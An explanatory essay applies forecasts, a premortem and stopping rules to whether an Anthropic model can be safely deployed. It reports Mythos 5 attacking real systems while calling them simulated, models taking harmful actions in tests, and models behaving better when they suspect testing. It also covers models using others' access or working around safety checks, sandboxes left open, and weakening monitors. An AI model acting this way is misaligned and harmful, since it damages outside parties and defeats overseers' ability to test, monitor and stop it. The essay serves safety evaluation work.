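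When Anthropic recreated the situation behind one of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in real work than in the test. But Mythos 5 had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation while it attacked real systems. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning shows that it thinks the setting is simulated.

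### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The group could look for runs in which the model had no suspicion. But if 96% of runs involve suspicion, only 40 of every 1,000 runs are free of it. At a misbehaviour rate of 3.1%, those 40 would include about one case of misbehaviour, so the group could detect only a large increase. Those runs may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as having shorter tasks.

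A better test would run each scenario in two versions, one obviously artificial and one that looks like ordinary work. Anthropic used a related method when it investigated the incidents, restarting models partway through the recorded events and changing the evidence about whether the environment was real. Clearer evidence that it was real made Mythos 5 acknowledge possible harm more readily, but didn't meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

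Suppose the group asks for 500 realistic scenarios. It first checks that the model voices suspicion much less often in them than in the artificial versions, because otherwise the comparison would show little. It also writes down what each explanation predicts before seeing the results:

| Scenarios with misbehaviour | If improvement | If suspicion | If stale test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
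| 20 to 29 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30 or more | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

With starting probabilities of 43%, 50% and 7%, a result below 20 would raise the probability of improvement to 79% and lower that of suspicion to 11%. A result of 30 or more would raise the probability of suspicion to 91%.

The experiment would do less to rule out a stale test, because the realistic versions keep the same temptations. To rule that out, outsiders would have to write scenarios with temptations unlike those Anthropic uses in training and testing. Anthropic admits that before the incidents it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. If these new scenarios still produced little misbehaviour, a stale test would be much less likely.

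### The premortem

Before the premortem, the group writes down its estimate that the deployment will fail. It defines failure as confirmed damage to an outside person or organisation, by 30 June 2027, after a deployed copy of the model uses access that nobody authorised. It puts the chance at 8% if the improvement is real and 20% under either of the other explanations:

0.43 × 8% + 0.50 × 20% + 0.07 × 20% = 15%

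The leader then announces that it is 30 June and the deployment has failed. Everyone writes down reasons alone, including the Anthropic employees in the group, and then they combine the lists into four causes:

| Cause | Probability that it leads to failure |
|---|---|
| Open environment: a sandbox was less isolated than its operators believed | 10% |
| Missed warning: monitoring failed to detect earlier misbehaviour, or nobody acted on it | 8% |
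| Behaviour outside tests: the model acted worse when it saw no sign of a test | 7% |
| Anything else | 5% |

A real failure could have several of these causes, so the group makes them exclusive by agreeing that a reviewer will go down the list and choose the first one that applies. The list runs from the easiest cause to establish to the hardest, since a reviewer can check a sandbox's settings more easily than a model's reasons. The last entry makes the list exhaustive.

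### Two paths to failure

The group picks two causes for a closer look and works backwards from each.

#### An open environment

In June, a customer discovers that an agent has damaged another company's records. The agent got out through a connection that the customer's engineers thought they had closed. A routine update had opened it in February, and nobody checked afterwards because Anthropic and the customer each thought the other was responsible.

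Something similar happened in testing, in all four incidents that Anthropic investigated. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set. It then searched roughly 481 million. An indicator that depends on someone reading transcripts later could easily come too late.

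The group therefore chooses an automatic check that tries to contact a harmless outside address from inside each sandbox. This should never succeed if the sandbox is closed, so a single success is strong evidence of a problem. Anthropic can also make models less likely to reach outside. O’Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut how often models reached outside by up to 96% (a figure unrelated to AISI's 96%). If a model would otherwise reach outside in 25% of cases, a 96% reduction would lower that to 1%.

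#### Behaviour outside tests

In this scenario, the model causes damage during a long, ordinary job. It can't finish with its own access, so it uses someone else's. It has done the same on a smaller scale for months, but users haven't complained because their work got done. Anthropic released the model without comparing its results on realistic and artificial tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives a baseline for the early signs. It reports that the model worked around safety checks or permissions to complete a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If Anthropic monitored 2 million completions a week, it would expect fewer than 200 such cases. Random variation would typically change that count by about 14 either way, so 300 in a week would need another explanation.

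A low count could also mean that the monitoring has got worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. The group asks Anthropic to plant known examples in the logs each week. If the monitors catch fewer than 90% of them, a low weekly count is no longer reassuring.

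#### Owners and stopping rules

| Indicator | Owner | Stopping rule | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sandbox check reaches an outside address | Head of infrastructure security | Stop all agents in that environment at the first success | Someone from another team confirms that it is closed |
| The model misbehaves in at least 30 of 500 realistic scenarios | Head of alignment testing | Let no new customers give the model access to sensitive systems | A new set of realistic scenarios produces fewer than 20 |
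| Monitors find at least 300 workarounds in a week | Head of monitoring | Limit the model to actions that a person approves | The owner explains the rise, and the count stays below 200 for two weeks |
| Monitors catch fewer than 90% of planted examples | Head of monitoring | Disregard the weekly count and let no more customers use the model | Monitors catch at least 90% for two weeks |

The numbers are invented, but the group can check whether they make sense. If the true rate of misbehaviour is still 3.1%, the probability of 30 or more cases in 500 scenarios is less than 1 in 1,000. If the rate has tripled, the rule will detect the change about 99% of the time. The group would have to look harder at the rule's drawbacks. Restricting the model after every week of unusual results would annoy customers, and an owner who expects that reaction may look for reasons not to act. Each owner needs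 the authority to apply the rule without asking the person responsible for sales.

AISI has shown that an organisation can stop and restart this way. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it was ready to resume most evaluation activity about two months after it reported the incident. But AISI set these conditions after the incident, whereas the group wants Anthropic to agree to its rules before release.

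Setting a number beforehand also addresses a complaint in the blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the model's misalignment risk is low, but he wants Anthropic to say what higher number on the biology tests would have triggered the next threshold.

### Reconciling the probabilities

The four causes add up to 30%, twice the group's overall estimate of 15%. This is probably the unpacking effect. An overall estimate of 15% implies an 85% chance of no failure, so the group has five exclusive possibilities that add up to 115%. Coherentization takes an equal share of the extra 15 points from each:

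{10, 8, 7, 5, 85} → {7, 5, 4, 2, 82}

The four causes now add up to 18%, which becomes the group's overall estimate.

The group should treat the 18% as rough. The calculation treats all five numbers as equally trustworthy, so the result depends partly on how finely the group divided the causes. If it had listed only two causes, still adding up to 30%, each of the three numbers would have moved by 5 points and the overall estimate would have been 20%. With eight causes, it would have been about 17%. A group that trusted its original 15% could have halved its estimates for the four causes, and one that thought the premortem had revealed new dangers could have justified raising the overall estimate to 30%. If members disagree, the record should include their separate estimates as well as the agreed one.

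The group wouldn't accept the claim as worded, because good behaviour in tests that the model may recognise as tests doesn't establish that the model is safe to deploy. The group might still support deployment with the stopping rules in place. An 18% chance of damage could be tolerable if the damage would be small and the benefits large, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. The group's definition of failure covers both minor and catastrophic damage, so it would need a separate estimate for severe harm before recommending deployment.

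### A record to score later

The group finishes by writing its forecasts in a form that someone else can check. For the realistic test, it weights the predictions it wrote down under each explanation by that explanation's updated probability (43%, 50% and 7%). For example, the chance of at least 30 cases is

0.43 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.07 × 0.20 = 39%

| Forecast, made on 5 December 2026 | Probability | Date of answer | Evidence the reviewer needs |
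|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in fewer than 20 of 500 realistic scenarios | 44% | 31 January 2027 | Full test results, including how often the model voiced suspicion |
| Misbehaviour in 20 to 29 | 18% | 31 January 2027 | The same |
| Misbehaviour in 30 or more | 39% | 31 January 2027 | The same |
| Deployment fails because of an open environment | 7% | 30 June 2027 | Incident reports and sandbox settings |
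| Deployment fails because of a missed warning | 5% | 30 June 2027 | Incident reports and monitoring logs |
| Deployment fails because of behaviour outside tests | 4% | 30 June 2027 | Incident reports and replays of the event |
| Deployment fails for any other reason | 2% | 30 June 2027 | Incident reports |
| Deployment does not fail | 82% | 30 June 2027 | A search for unreported incidents |

The first three add up to 101% because of rounding. The record also includes the starting probabilities, the matrix, the definition of failure, and the owners and stopping rules. It applies only to this version of the model. If Anthropic replaces the model or a stopping rule takes it out of use before 30 June, the reviewer marks the unresolved forecasts as void, so that nobody counts an early withdrawal as a correct prediction of safety.

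The Brier score will be 0.06 if the deployment doesn't fail and 1.34 if it does. Neither score would show whether 18% was a good estimate, because a fair judgement would need similar records for many models. The reviewer can learn more by checking whether the premortem included the cause of any failure, whether an indicator changed before the damage, whether its owner followed the rule, and how often the rules stopped the model when nothing was wrong.

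The choice of reviewer matters too, and an outsider's position can be limited. METR's October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the report's internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, and METR expects different terms in future. Someone scoring this record would need the logs and raw test results as well as Anthropic's summary of them, and the right to publish a bad score. The group should also give the reviewer a dated copy before the release, so that nobody can revise the forecasts once the answers begin to arrive.
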